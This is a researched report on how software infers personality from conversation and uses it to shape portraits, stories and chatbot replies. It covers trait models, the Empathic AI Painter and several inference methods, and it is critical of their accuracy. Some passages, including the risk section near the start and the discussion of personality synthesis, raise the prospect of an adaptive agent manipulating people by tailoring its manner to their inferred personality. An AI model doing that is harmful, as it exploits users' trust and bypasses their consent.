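# Inferring Personality from Conversation to Shape Generated Content: Methods, Accuracy and Risks

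## Personality traits, types and the steps from a conversation to generated content

Some AI systems estimate a person's personality from what they say in a conversation, then use the estimate to shape what they generate for that person, such as a portrait, a story, a message or the next reply in a chat. The practice belongs to personality computing, a research field between psychology and computer science. *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* (Celli et al., 2025) dates the field's beginning to 2005, when researchers first classified personality automatically from text. For years, this required a program trained on texts by people who had also filled in a personality questionnaire. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, removed that requirement. A developer can now tell such a model in plain words to rate a speaker, without supplying any training examples.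 This is called zero-shot prompting.

Developers build these systems because people differ in what suits them, and long questionnaires are a tedious way to find out. Celli and colleagues list uses in advertising, music playlists, game difficulty, teaching, therapy chatbots and the screening of job candidates. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) adds that fixed questionnaires often miss how behaviour shifts with context, whereas a conversation allows follow-up questions when an answer is unclear. One risk is that the inferred personality may be wrong, which does little harm if it is used to choose a playlist but a great deal if it affects a diagnosis or a loan. Another is that the person may never have agreed to be assessed, since someone who asks a chatbot for travel tips does not expect a psychological test. A third is that a company that knows which tone works on a particular person can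 use it to sell to them or persuade them.

### Traits and types

A personality trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel and act in a certain way, which psychologists measure as a position on a scale. A personality state is how someone thinks, feels and acts at one moment, and it may differ from the trait. For example, an introvert may talk all evening among close friends. A single conversation records a state, so software that infers a trait from it must rely on a guess about how typical the person's behavior was.

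The standard trait model in psychology is the Big Five. It came from studies of the adjectives people use to describe themselves and each other, which found that a few broad dimensions account for most of them. Critics object that such traits only describe people and correspond to nothing inside them. The usual reply, according to Vinciarelli and Mohammadi (2014) in *A Survey of Personality Computing*, is that decades of studies keep finding the same five traits across situations and cultures. However, Celli and colleagues report that some researchers find no support for the openness trait in Chinese, Japanese and Philippine samples.

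The adjectives in the table come from Vinciarelli and Mohammadi. The everyday examples are adapted from the Mini-IPIP, a 20-item questionnaire, as presented in OpenStax's *Big Five Scale description*.

| Trait | Adjectives for a high scorer | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | curious, imaginative, artistic | has a vivid imagination |
| Conscientiousness | organised, reliable, thorough | gets chores done right away |
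| Extraversion | outgoing, talkative, energetic | is the life of the party |
| Agreeableness | kind, forgiving, trusting | sympathises with others' feelings |
| Neuroticism | anxious, tense, touchy | has frequent mood swings |

Two of the trait names mislead people outside psychology. *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* (Soto and John, 2017) renamed neuroticism "negative emotionality" because "neurotic" still sounds like a medical term in everyday speech. It also replaced "openness" with "open-mindedness" because many readers took "openness" to mean sociability. A chatbot that tells its user she is "high in neuroticism" has the same problem.

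A personality type, by contrast, is a category that a person as a whole belongs to. The best-known types come from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a questionnaire that sorts people by assigning them one letter from each of four pairs. The Myers-Briggs Company's *The Four Myers-Briggs Preference Pairs* explains E, I, S, N, T and F. This report's account of J and P follows Celli and colleagues.

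- **E or I**, extraversion or introversion: whether a person draws energy from people and events or from reflection.
- **S or N**, sensing or intuition: whether a person prefers concrete information or associations and possibilities.
- **T or F**, thinking or feeling: whether a person decides by detached logic or by weighing human values and motives.
- **J or P**, judging or perceiving: whether a person prefers structure or likes change.

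The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) sorts people into 16 types, such as INTJ and ESFP, by choosing between two options on each of four dimensions. Celli and colleagues call the test very controversial and write that the psychological literature consistently finds no validity in it. People who take it twice also do not always get the same type. Computer scientists sometimes use it anyway because plenty of online text already has MBTI labels, and classification algorithms handle categories more easily than positions on a scale.

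### Scores, correlation, reliability and validity

The BFI-2 is a questionnaire of 60 short statements, twelve for each trait, which people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Four of the extraversion statements concern sociability: "is outgoing, sociable", "is talkative", "tends to be quiet" and "is sometimes shy, introverted". Suppose someone answers 4, 4, 2 and 3. Agreeing with the last two statements indicates lower extraversion, so the scorer subtracts those answers from 6, which turns the 2 into 4 and leaves the 3 unchanged. The sociability score is the average of 4, 4, 4 and 3, which is 3.75. The full extraversion score is calculated in the same way from all twelve answers.

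Half the statements for each trait are scored in reverse so that people who agree with everything don't get extreme scores. Someone who answers 5 to all twelve gets six fives and six ones, which average 3, the middle of the scale.

The result is a self-report score. An inferred score is one that software assigns from what a person said or wrote. To compare the two, researchers usually compute a correlation, written *r*, which measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It runs from −1 through 0, meaning no linear relation, to 1, a perfect one. Here are five invented people with two extraversion scores each:

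| | Ann | Ben | Cem | Dora | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Inferred score | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Both rows average 3. For each person, one takes the distance of each score from that average and multiplies the two distances; for Ann this is (−2) × (−1) = 2. The five products add up to 2. One then divides by the square root of the two rows' summed squared distances, 10 and 4, multiplied together:

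r = 2 / √(10 × 4) ≈ 0.32

With a correlation of this size, the inferred scores are related to the self-reports across the group but are still badly wrong for some of its members. Ben describes himself as fairly quiet but gets a 4, and Dora describes herself as outgoing but gets a 2. The square of *r* is 0.10, so a straight-line prediction from the inferred scores would account for a tenth of the variation in the self-reports.

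A high correlation can also hide a systematic error. If the software had returned 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, the correlation would be a perfect 1, although four of the five scores would be too high. A program that called everyone above 3 an extravert would give that label to four people, while the questionnaire scores would give it to only two.

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated. Soto and John had 110 students fill in the BFI-2 again after about eight weeks, and the two sets of scores correlated between 0.76 and 0.84, depending on the trait. A measurement is valid if it measures what it is supposed to, and it can be reliable without being valid. Software that rated extraversion by counting the words in a transcript would give that transcript the same score every time, but the score might only reflect how fast the person types.

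Nobody can observe a trait directly, so researchers test a measure's validity by comparing it with other measures. Soto and John asked people who knew 184 of the students well, mostly friends and romantic partners, to describe them on the same questionnaire. The students' own scores correlated with these descriptions at 0.69 for extraversion and 0.42 for open-mindedness, and averaged 0.56 across the five traits. That is good agreement by the standards of the field, but two honest judges can still differ considerably about the same person.

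Self-reports are an imperfect yardstick because people may answer dishonestly and the questionnaire may be too short. A job applicant, for example, has an obvious reason to disagree with "I tend to be lazy". Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)*, the questionnaire's official page, offers 30- and 15-item forms but recommends the full version for most studies because it is more reliable and valid. A study that checks software against a very short questionnaire may therefore find a low correlation partly because the questionnaire is noisy.

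### Recognition, perception and synthesis

How well software performs also depends on whose view of the person it is meant to match. Vinciarelli and Mohammadi divided personality computing into tasks whose names the field still uses. Automatic personality recognition estimates the speaker's own traits, which in practice means the scores the speaker would give themselves on a questionnaire. Automatic personality perception estimates how observers see the speaker. Researchers usually ask several people to rate the speaker and have the software predict the average rating. *First Impressions* (2018), a survey of work on images and video, calls personality as observers see it "apparent personality".

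Personality recognition means inferring someone's actual personality, while personality perception means inferring the personality that observers would attribute to them. If a sociable man is nervous in a recorded interview and answers in half-sentences, software that rates him as reserved has failed at recognition but probably succeeded at perception. A language model working from a transcript has only the evidence that an outside observer would have, yet researchers commonly check its scores against self-reports.

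Automatic personality synthesis gives a machine wording, a voice or gestures that lead people to attribute chosen traits to it. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026), for instance, uses every Big Five trait except neuroticism to set the tone in which a chatbot recovers from its own errors. *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (2026) describes a German-language prototype that combines recognition with synthesis, inferring personality from short texts and adapting the chatbot's own personality during the exchange. Celli and colleagues warn that an agent that becomes good at inferring people's personalities, anticipating their impressions and adjusting its manner could manipulate them.

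### From conversation to artefact

The path from a conversation to generated content has five steps, and some systems add a sixth.

1. **Collect speech or text.** The person answers set questions or just chats. If the person speaks, software usually turns the speech into text.
2. **Infer scores.** A program estimates the traits from the words. The basic prompt in *AI YOU Town* (2026) tells a language model to act as a personality analysis expert, to use only the conversation provided, and to return five scores between 0 and 1. The model may add a figure for its confidence.
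3. **Turn the scores into a label.** A personality label is the category or adjective that the system attaches to the person. Early researchers often split scores at the average or the median, so that everyone fell on one side or the other. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), which rates chatbots and not people, attaches words to a scale from 1, "very low", to 5, "very high". It also instructs the rating model to choose 3 when the evidence is weak. A 3 can therefore stand for an average speaker or for one who revealed nothing, and only the written justification tells them apart.
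4. **Map the label to settings.** A mapping is the rule that turns a label or score into instructions for the generator, such as "muted colours" or "more reassurance".
5. **Produce the artefact.** The artefact is whatever the generator makes for the person. It may be a text, a chatbot reply or a picture, as with the Empathic AI Painter, which goes from five questions to a portrait.
6. **Store the label, optionally.** The system keeps it for later use, for example in a chatbot's memory, the notes about a user that carry over from one conversation to the next.

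Some systems combine these steps. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) compares three versions of a booking assistant, with language models playing the users. One version receives no personality information. Another receives the user's trait and a description of it, and may adjust how much detail and reassurance it gives and how it makes recommendations. The third receives only an instruction to adapt to whatever personality the dialogue reveals. That single instruction covers every step from inference to reply, and the system need not record a label that a user could ask to see or correct.

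Suppose a user named Ruth asks a travel chatbot to plan a weekend away, and mentions that she wants no crowds and would like everything booked in advance. From these remarks the chatbot infers an extraversion score of 2.1 and a conscientiousness score of 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and labels her "introverted, organised". The chatbot matches that label with quiet scenes, soft colours and detailed timetables, so it gives Ruth an hour-by-hour plan with a picture of an empty beach on the cover. It also saves the label. When she asks it months later for a speech for her sister's wedding, it writes something short and subdued. Ruth is in fact rather sociable, and had asked for quiet that weekend because she had just spent five days working at a trade fair.

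## The Empathic AI Painter: from five questions to a portrait

The Empathic AI Painter is an early system that covers the whole path from conversation to picture. A team at Simon Fraser University (SFU) in Canada showed it in December 2019 at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in Vancouver. *Empathic AI Painter* (Yalçın, Abukhodair and DiPaola, 2020) describes it as a model of a portrait artist who talks with the sitter before choosing colours and brushwork. *Empathy based Affective Portrait Painter*, a conference abstract by DiPaola and Yalcin, adds that the portrait should capture the sitter's mood as well as the outward likeness. The system predates today's chatbots, so the team built it from separate programs that each do one job, which makes it easy to examine one part at a time.

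### The sitting

Visitors first agreed to take part and to let the team use their portrait. The team then photographed them under controlled lighting. Next, the visitors sat down in front of a webcam and a microphone and greeted an avatar, a three-dimensional human figure on a screen. They held down a button to speak to it.

While a visitor spoke, Google's speech recognition service transcribed the words, and another program rated the text as positive, neutral or negative. At the same time, a neural network sorted the visitor's facial expression into categories such as anger, joy and surprise, a kind of analysis that some laws now restrict. The avatar copied the expression and nodded during pauses, which had made it seem more empathic in the group's earlier experiments. It then reacted to the answer and asked the next question, until it had a satisfactory answer for each of the five traits.

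The facial analysis helped the avatar respond, while the personality category, as Yalçın and colleagues describe it, came from the answers. DiPaola suggested a broader analysis in SFU's news item *Conversing with chatbots* (2019), saying that the avatar could evaluate words, facial expression and "voice stress" much as a human would. Yalçın and colleagues describe no analysis of voice stress in their paper.

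### The five questions

The questions are based on the NEO-PI-R, a long Big Five questionnaire. It has 240 statements, 48 for each trait, according to *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*. Yalçın and colleagues give its length as 120 statements, 25 for each trait, but 25 for each of five traits would make 125. Their team replaced the statements with one question per trait, worded as small talk for a conference.

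The NEO-PI-R divides each trait into six narrower parts, called facets. The table shows the painter's questions beside the facets listed in *Personality and Personality Disorders in Urban and Rural Africa*.

| Trait | The avatar's question | Facets of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | How do you like the conference so far, is it interesting to you? | fantasy, aesthetics, feelings, actions, ideas, values |
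| Conscientiousness | Don't you think the conferences are always a bit chaotic? | competence, order, dutifulness, achievement, self-discipline, deliberation |
| Extraversion | Do you normally talk and interact with a lot of people? | warmth, gregariousness, assertiveness, activity, excitement seeking, positive emotions |
| Agreeableness | How about agents? Do you trust me in sharing how you feel? | trust, straightforwardness, altruism, compliance, modesty, tender-mindedness |
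| Neuroticism | How do you feel about your portrait being displayed on the screen? | anxiety, hostility, depression, self-consciousness, impulsiveness, vulnerability |

The extraversion question is the best of the five. It asks what the visitor "normally" does, so it is meant to capture a lasting tendency. It also resembles "Talk to a lot of different people at parties", a statement from an established questionnaire that *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model* (Johnson, 2014) uses to measure gregariousness. But it captures little about the other five facets of extraversion, and a quiet person who works at a help desk would also have to answer yes.

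The openness question is about one event. Most people who travel to an AI conference are interested in AI, and if nearly everyone gives the same answer, it can't be used to distinguish their levels of openness. Someone who says no may have just come from a dull talk rather than be low in openness.

The conscientiousness question is about conferences, not the visitor. Someone may complain of chaos because they are very organised and disorder bothers them, or because they are disorganised and wrote down the wrong room number. The complaint could therefore indicate high or low conscientiousness, and Yalçın and colleagues do not say which it counts towards. The words "Don't you think" also encourage people to agree. A questionnaire can offset this with reversed statements, but a single question can't.

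For agreeableness, the avatar asks about trust, which is one facet of the trait. However, a visitor who distrusts a program with a camera may still trust other people. Visitors may also have been reluctant to admit to the avatar that they distrusted it. In *Media Equation Revisited*, 63 people talked for ten minutes with an animated agent called Max, and they rated Max more favourably when Max itself asked for the rating. The wider evidence for such politeness is mixed. *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) studied it in computer-based interviews, but a related 2020 experiment by Leichtmann and Nitsch did not support the effect for robots.

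Unease about a portrait on a public screen is closest to self-consciousness, one of the six facets of neuroticism. Johnson's questionnaire measures that facet with statements such as "Am afraid to draw attention to myself". But people may also dislike such a display because they care about privacy or don't want to approve a picture they haven't seen yet. And someone who lies awake worrying about money may still enjoy seeing her face on a large monitor. Another problem is that a visitor who answers "I'd rather you didn't" is making a request, which the system treats as evidence of a trait. The paper mentions no step at which such an answer would keep the portrait off the screen.

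One question per trait can work reasonably well if researchers develop it carefully. Gosling, Rentfrow and Swann (2003), in *A very brief measure of the Big-Five personality domains*, wrote five items that people rate from 1 to 7. The item for conscientiousness begins with "Dependable, organized" and adds six more descriptions, such as "hard working" and "NOT careless". The researchers gave the items to 1,704 students, who also took an established 44-item test. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.80 for extraversion but only 0.48 for openness, with an average of 0.65.

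Gosling and colleagues' pilot study shows why such trials are necessary. They first used the single word "Conscientious", and students' ratings correlated with the longer test at only 0.22, apparently because laypeople found the word hard to interpret. With the new wording, the correlation in the main study was 0.65. Even so, they recommended a ten-item version, and only when researchers need a very short measure or personality is not their main topic. Yalçın and colleagues report no comparable trial of the painter's questions.

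### From five answers to a category

The painter's software next selected the two traits that stood out most and looked up their combination in the Abridged Big Five Circumplex, a chart of personality adjectives from Hofstee, de Raad and Goldberg (1992), *Integration of the Big Five and Circumplex Approaches to Trait Structure*. The chart was designed to show that most trait words mix two traits. "Sociable", for instance, suggests extraversion with some agreeableness, while "bossy" suggests extraversion without it.

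To build the chart, Hofstee and colleagues used 636 descriptions in which students had rated themselves or someone they knew on hundreds of adjectives. They calculated how strongly each adjective is associated with each of the Big Five traits, called its loading on that trait, and kept the two largest loadings, ignoring the sign. "Domineering" has a loading of 0.43 on extraversion and −0.29 on agreeableness, so it belongs in the cell for high extraversion and low agreeableness. If the largest loading is at least 3.73 times the next one, the word counts as a pure example of a single trait. "Extraverted" qualifies, with loadings of 0.65 and 0.09.

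The number of cells follows from the design. Five traits with a high and a low end each make ten ends. Each end can stand alone or combine with one of the eight ends of the other four traits, which gives nine possibilities:

10 × (1 + 8) = 90

Six of the 90 cells contain no adjectives, because Hofstee and colleagues found no words for those combinations. The stronger of the two traits comes first, so high extraversion with some openness is a different cell from high openness with some extraversion.

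Suppose a visitor named Jonas talks with the avatar. The table shows answers invented for this example and how the software might rate them. The last column gives the probability the software assigns to each rating.

| Trait | Jonas's answer | Rating | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Very much, the talks are fascinating | positive | 0.93 |
| Conscientiousness | Maybe a little | neutral | 0.58 |
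| Extraversion | Yes, I love meeting people | positive | 0.96 |
| Agreeableness | I suppose so | neutral | 0.61 |
| Neuroticism | It's fine | neutral | 0.55 |

Yalçın and colleagues write that the software chose the dominant traits from the ratings and their probabilities, but they give no formula. The simplest rule would be to set aside the neutral answers and rank the rest by probability. Under that rule, extraversion comes first for Jonas and openness second. The adjectives for that order include "expressive", "adventurous", "spontaneous" and "witty". If the two probabilities had been reversed, his adjectives would have included "theatrical", "worldly", "eloquent" and "inquisitive".

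Under this rule, a difference of 0.03 decides how the system describes him, even though that difference has little to do with his personality. The probability is the software's estimate of how likely a sentence is to be positive, so a mildly sociable person who says "Yes, I love it" will get a higher number than a very sociable person who mumbles.

The conscientiousness question can cause larger errors. If Jonas had instead said, "It's a complete mess, I keep getting lost", and the software had rated this as negative with a probability of 0.98, conscientiousness would rank first and extraversion second. If the complaint counted as low conscientiousness, his adjectives would be "reckless", "unruly" and "devil-may-care". If it counted as a dislike of disorder, and so as high conscientiousness, they would be "alert", "ambitious", "firm" and "purposeful".

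The painter sorts people with a chart that Hofstee and colleagues designed for sorting words. Two traits are often enough to describe an adjective, but a person has a position on all five, and the painter drops three of them. Hofstee and colleagues cautioned that types need not fit into one of the boxes, and that blends of three or more traits may be interesting and useful. Words in the same box can also differ a good deal. For example, the box for pure extraversion contains both "talkative" and "aggressive", which most people would want portrayed differently.

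### From the category to the painting

The team made a table linking each personality category to a painting style. Art experts in the research group first matched styles to categories independently, then agreed on a common version. The team planned to verify the result in a study with art and psychology students but did not have time before the conference. The published paper includes sample portraits with their adjectives but not the table, so readers cannot check the individual choices.

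The experts' agreement makes the system consistent, because the same category always leads to the same style, but it does not show that other people would associate that style with the trait. The paper does not report how often the experts agreed before they discussed their choices. Mostly matching choices at that stage would be some evidence of a shared association between styles and traits, while mostly different ones would make the table closer to a compromise.

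The software then turned the photograph into a painting in three phases. The first phase, which was the same for everyone, separated the person from the background and adjusted the light so that one side of the face stood out, as in a Rembrandt portrait.

The system used the personality category in the second phase. The team modified Deep Dream, a technique that repeatedly changes a picture so that it contains more of the patterns a neural network has learned. Such networks usually learn from photographs of objects, but the team trained its own on 160,000 paintings by 3,000 artists. An average of about 53 paintings per artist is very little for learning an individual style, so the team had to develop a special training method.

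In the last phase, a program called ePainterly used the category again to change the picture's surface texture and colours and redraw it in brushstrokes. This also removed some of the visual noise from the previous phase. The visitor and the crowd could see the finished portrait in an online gallery and on a large monitor.

None of these phases can correct a wrong category. If the software has wrongly classified Jonas as reckless, it will paint his portrait to match.

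### What the team measured

The demonstration lasted three hours. Of the 42 people assigned to test the system, 26 completed both the photograph and the conversation, which took about five minutes. The system placed these 26 people in 17 different personality categories.

That variety is weak evidence that the system responded to individual people. A program that ignored the answers and gave each of the 26 visitors one of the 90 categories at random would have produced about 23 different categories on average.

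Yalçın and colleagues also checked how well the avatar understood its visitors. On average, it recognised 84.72% of the speech correctly, and it categorised 82.51% of the correctly recognised speech properly as answers to the questionnaire. Multiplying the two figures shows how much got through both steps:

0.8472 × 0.8251 ≈ 0.70

The system therefore mishandled about 30% of what visitors said at some stage. If each visitor had given exactly five answers and the errors had been independent, it would have handled all five correctly for only about one visitor in six (0.70⁵ ≈ 0.17). The real share may have been higher, because the avatar continued until it had a satisfactory answer to each question.

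The 82.51% figure measures how well the software understood visitors' answers, not how accurately it assessed their personalities. If a visitor says that the conference is chaotic and the software records a complaint about chaos, that counts as a success, even if the software then wrongly labels her careless. None of the visitors took a full personality test for comparison, so the demonstration provides no estimate of how often the labels were right.

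The study could have compared the painter's scores with those from a questionnaire such as Johnson's, which is free and has 24 statements for each trait. But with only 26 people, the comparison would have shown little. If the two sets of extraversion scores had correlated at 0.3, the 95% confidence interval would have run from about −0.1 to 0.6.

The evidence that the portraits reflect personality is anecdotal. Many participants asked for high-resolution copies, and people at the conference told the team the pictures seemed to capture the sitters' personalities quite well. Yalçın and colleagues say they intend to validate this feedback. But people may want a copy because the picture is attractive, and they readily accept flattering or vague descriptions of themselves as accurate. A better test would be to show sitters several portraits of themselves in different styles, without saying which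 one the system had chosen, and ask which fits them best.

Two members of the team later tested their portrait styles more thoroughly, but for emotion rather than personality. In *Creating an Emotionally Aware Portrait System Prototype*, Abukhodair and DiPaola (2025) showed 120 styles to 160 people, with 40 people rating each style by choosing from 20 emotions arranged in a wheel. Some styles, such as one that came out as "dreamy", drew similar responses from most viewers. Others divided viewers so much that the average was misleading. For one style, the average was "tragic", although very few people had chosen that word.

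The researchers then used these ratings to choose 20 styles, one for each emotion, and showed six people their own portraits. The participants rated the match between emotion and style at 5.6 out of 7, but they could see which emotion each picture was meant to express, which makes a match easier to find. Abukhodair and DiPaola write that earlier work had lacked a robust and valid way of translating emotions into portrait styles. They offer one, but they did not test the painter's table for matching personality to style.

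## How software infers personality from what people say

The Empathic AI Painter classified each answer only as positive, neutral or negative. Other systems extract more information from what people say. Some present a questionnaire as a chat, some count words, some use a neural network trained on data from people with known personality scores, and some prompt a large language model for a rating.

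An invented exchange shows how differently these methods interpret the same words. A chatbot asks Nadia about her weekend, and she answers, "We had friends over on Saturday and laughed all evening. On Sunday I didn't see anyone. I needed to be alone." The chatbot then asks about the week ahead, and she says, "I'm worried about my talk on Thursday. I made a list and finished the slides, so maybe it'll be fine."

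Her 41 words describe a sociable evening, a solitary day, some nerves and some preparation. They reveal almost nothing about her openness.

### A questionnaire carried on as a chat

A human interviewer would probably ask Nadia why she needed to be alone. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PsyDI*, present a chatbot that automates this kind of follow-up. It assigns people an MBTI type in these steps:

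1. **Collect statements.** The user picks labels such as her occupation and hobbies, names a favourite song, writes what is on her mind and answers some fixed questions. PsyDI turns all of this into short statements.
2. **Build a profile.** A scoring model rates each statement on the four MBTI letter pairs. PsyDI converts the ratings into a score for each of the 16 types.
3. **Find the doubtful point.** PsyDI compares the two leading types. For Nadia these might be ESFJ and ISFJ, which differ only in the first letter. It then picks a statement that bears strongly on that letter but could fit either type, perhaps the one about Sunday.
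4. **Ask about it.** A language model, GPT-3.5 in the published version, asks three to five questions, usually with answers to choose from. Nadia might see "Quiet days give me my energy back" and "I was tired, but I'd have liked company". She can also answer in her own words.
5. **Summarise.** The language model condenses the exchange into one self-description, such as "After an evening with friends I need a day alone to recover."
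6. **Update the profile.** The scoring model rates the new statement, which here moves the profile towards ISFJ. After four or five rounds, PsyDI presents a type, an explanation and a generated picture of the user's temperament.

For each personality type, the update adds a fraction of the new statement's value to the type's score, and the fraction depends on the score so far. The value is a percentile, so 0.75 for ISFJ means that the statement is more typical of that type than 75% of the statements from ISFJ writers in the training data.

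Li and colleagues trained the scoring model on Reddit posts by people who had stated their MBTI type. Nobody had marked how clearly each post reflected its writer's type, so the researchers used ChatGPT to predict the types. If ChatGPT gave the correct type a probability of 70% for one INFP post and 50% for another, the first post counted as more typical of an INFP. The scoring model learned to rank posts in the same order, so its scores partly reflect how ChatGPT classifies posts.

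The training did correct one obvious fault, which was scoring a statement higher when its text was repeated. Li and colleagues paired statements with copies that repeated the same text three times. GPT-4 preferred the shorter version in only 27.6% of these pairs, while the trained English model preferred it in 98.9%.

The summaries pose a harder problem because the language model writes the answer options and then the self-description that the scoring model rates. Nadia may never have thought of her Sunday as recovery until she saw the word on the screen.

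Li and colleagues tested PsyDI mostly on Character.AI chatbots that play particular MBTI types. PsyDI ranked the intended type among its top three for most of the 16 bots. In another test, they gave an INFP bot several random starting profiles, and its INFP score started between 35 and 50 and rose above 80. PsyDI can therefore recover from a poor start, at least with a bot.

However, a bot playing an INFP reproduces what people write about INFPs. Li and colleagues found that bots' answers were often at least as typical of their type as human answers. They see this as a reason to use bots as test subjects, but it also suggests that bots are easier to classify than people. More than 3,000 people have used PsyDI online, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it has not had rigorous reliability testing.

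*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* uses a simpler chat design to measure the Big Five. One language model holds 20 short conversations with each person, and a second model scores all the transcripts together.

### Word counts and learned weights

Older programs counted words and ignored the meaning of sentences. The best-known one, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), uses categories that human judges drew up, such as family, anxiety and negation. It calculates the percentage of a text's words that fall into each category. In Nadia's answers, "I", "I'm" and "my" account for five of the 41 words, or 12%.

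Researchers then check which categories correlate with which traits. *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment* (2022) combines results from 31 samples totaling 85,724 people. The table shows the correlations between some of Nadia's words and self-reported traits. These figures come from the paper's supplement and are corrected for noise in the personality questionnaires.

| Nadia's words | Category | Extraversion | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism |
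|---|---|---|---|---|
| friends | friends | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| we | "we" | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| laughed | positive emotion | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| I, I'm, my | "I" | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.10 |
| worried | anxiety | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.09 |
| didn't | negation | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| maybe | tentative words | −0.07 | −0.06 | 0.03 |

For extraversion, "friends" and "maybe" cancel each other out. Several words point towards neuroticism, but all the links are very weak. Across the meta-analysis, the strongest correlation for each trait was between 0.08 and 0.14. The 52 categories together explained 5.1% of the variation in how people described themselves, but 38.5% of the variation in how observers described them. Word counts are therefore much better suited to predicting observers' descriptions (perception) than self-descriptions (recognition).

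Turning the counts into a score requires a weight for each category:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each *x* is the share of words in one category, and each *b* is a number that the program learns from people who have also filled in a questionnaire. It chooses the weights that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the questionnaire scores, usually by minimising the sum of the squared errors. Suppose it has learned a starting value of 3.4 for extraversion, a weight of 0.05 for friends and a weight of −0.04 for tentative words. Each category makes up 2.4% of Nadia's words, so her score is

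3.4 + 0.05 × 2.4 − 0.04 × 2.4 ≈ 3.42

That is almost exactly the starting value. The result also depends heavily on chance, because with so few words, a second "we" would double that category's share.

Fixed categories miss words that nobody thought to include. In *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (2013), Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues instead searched the Facebook messages of 75,000 volunteers for any words, phrases or topics that correlated with their personality scores. Neurotic people used "sick of" and "depressed" more than others, introverts mentioned anime and manga more, and emotionally stable people mentioned basketball and meetings more. In *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language* (2014), Park, Schwartz and colleagues used this method to build a predictive model from the language and questionnaire scores of 66,732 Facebook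 users.

Weights learned from one kind of text may fail on another. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of "crude", which may be negative in a student essay but is neutral in a report on crude oil. The same trait can also appear differently in different kinds of text. *PsychAdapter* describes a text generator trained on tweets and blog posts. When set to low agreeableness, it used coarse language when imitating tweets but was more polite when imitating blog posts.

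### Language encoders

A word counter counts "alone" the same way whether Nadia needed to be alone or felt alone. A language encoder is a neural network that represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. BERT, a widely used encoder, was trained to do this partly by predicting hidden words in a large collection of texts. Developers can then fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular task.

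*Explainable Personality Prediction Using Answers to Open-Ended Interview Questions* (Dai, Jayaratne and Jayatilleke, 2022) fine-tuned BERT to predict job applicants' personalities from their interview answers. All three authors worked for Sapia, whose online interview platform supplied the data. Applicants typed answers to five to seven questions, such as "Describe a time when you missed a deadline or personal commitment."

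The researchers first trained BERT further on about 3 million answers, without personality scores, so that it would learn the language of interviews. They called the result InterviewBERT. They then trained a separate version for each of the six traits in the HEXACO model, which include honesty-humility. Each version learned to predict applicants' self-ratings on one trait from their answers, using data from between 8,317 and 23,293 people, depending on the trait.

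The fine-tuned encoder turned each answer into 768 numbers. A random forest then averaged the predictions of 100 decision trees to convert those numbers into a trait score. The researchers averaged the scores for all of a person's answers, which worked better than averaging the lists of numbers first and predicting one score from the result.

The inferred scores correlated with the self-ratings at 0.373 on average, compared with 0.333 for a method based on word frequencies and topics and 0.343 for one that gives each word the same numbers in every sentence. Taking context into account therefore helped only slightly. In an earlier study of similar interviews, two of the researchers had reached 0.387 using word frequencies and topics from all of a person's answers joined together.

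InterviewBERT also picked up at least one misleading pattern. It tended to give longer answers slightly higher emotionality scores (*r* = 0.13 in one version), even though answer length had almost no relation to how emotional applicants said they were (*r* = 0.02). The researchers can highlight the words the model gave most attention to, but these words are not necessarily good evidence of a trait.

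The study excluded answers of fewer than 50 words, so Nadia's would not have qualified. Even a longer reply might be a poor fit, because people describe a weekend to a chatbot differently from how they present themselves to an employer.

### Prompting a large language model

In *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) compared two ways of getting personality scores by zero-shot prompting. They used GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, on interviews with 102 people, 96 of them men. The participants spoke for up to three minutes on each of five topics, including the previous day and a recent challenge.

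The direct prompt contained an instruction to act as an expert psychologist, a list of each trait's facets and a request for five scores from 1 to 5. For Nadia, the model might return 3.2 for neuroticism without showing how it weighed her worry against her preparation.

The other prompt had the model rate the speaker on the BFI-10, a questionnaire with ten statements, two per trait, one of which is reverse-scored.

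| Trait | Scored as it stands | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Has an active imagination | Has few artistic interests |
| Conscientiousness | Does a thorough job | Tends to be lazy |
| Extraversion | Is outgoing, sociable | Is reserved |
| Agreeableness | Is generally trusting | Tends to find fault with others |
| Neuroticism | Gets nervous easily | Is relaxed, handles stress well |

Ordinary arithmetic then gives the trait score:

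trait score = (normal statement + (6 − reversed statement)) / 2

Suppose the model gives Nadia a 4 for "Gets nervous easily", because she is worried about her talk, and a 3 for "Is relaxed, handles stress well", because she dealt with the worry by preparing. Her neuroticism score is

(4 + (6 − 3)) / 2 = 3.5

A developer can now see which judgement produced the score. But the model also has to rate Nadia's artistic interests, which she hasn't mentioned.

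Zhu and colleagues found that the direct scores barely correlated with participants' self-report scores (−0.09 to 0.20). They report that rating the statements first improved accuracy, mainly meaning that the average inferred score moved closer to the average self-report score. This happened in six of eight comparisons for the four traits other than extraversion. The published extraversion figures do not match the ratings of the individual statements.

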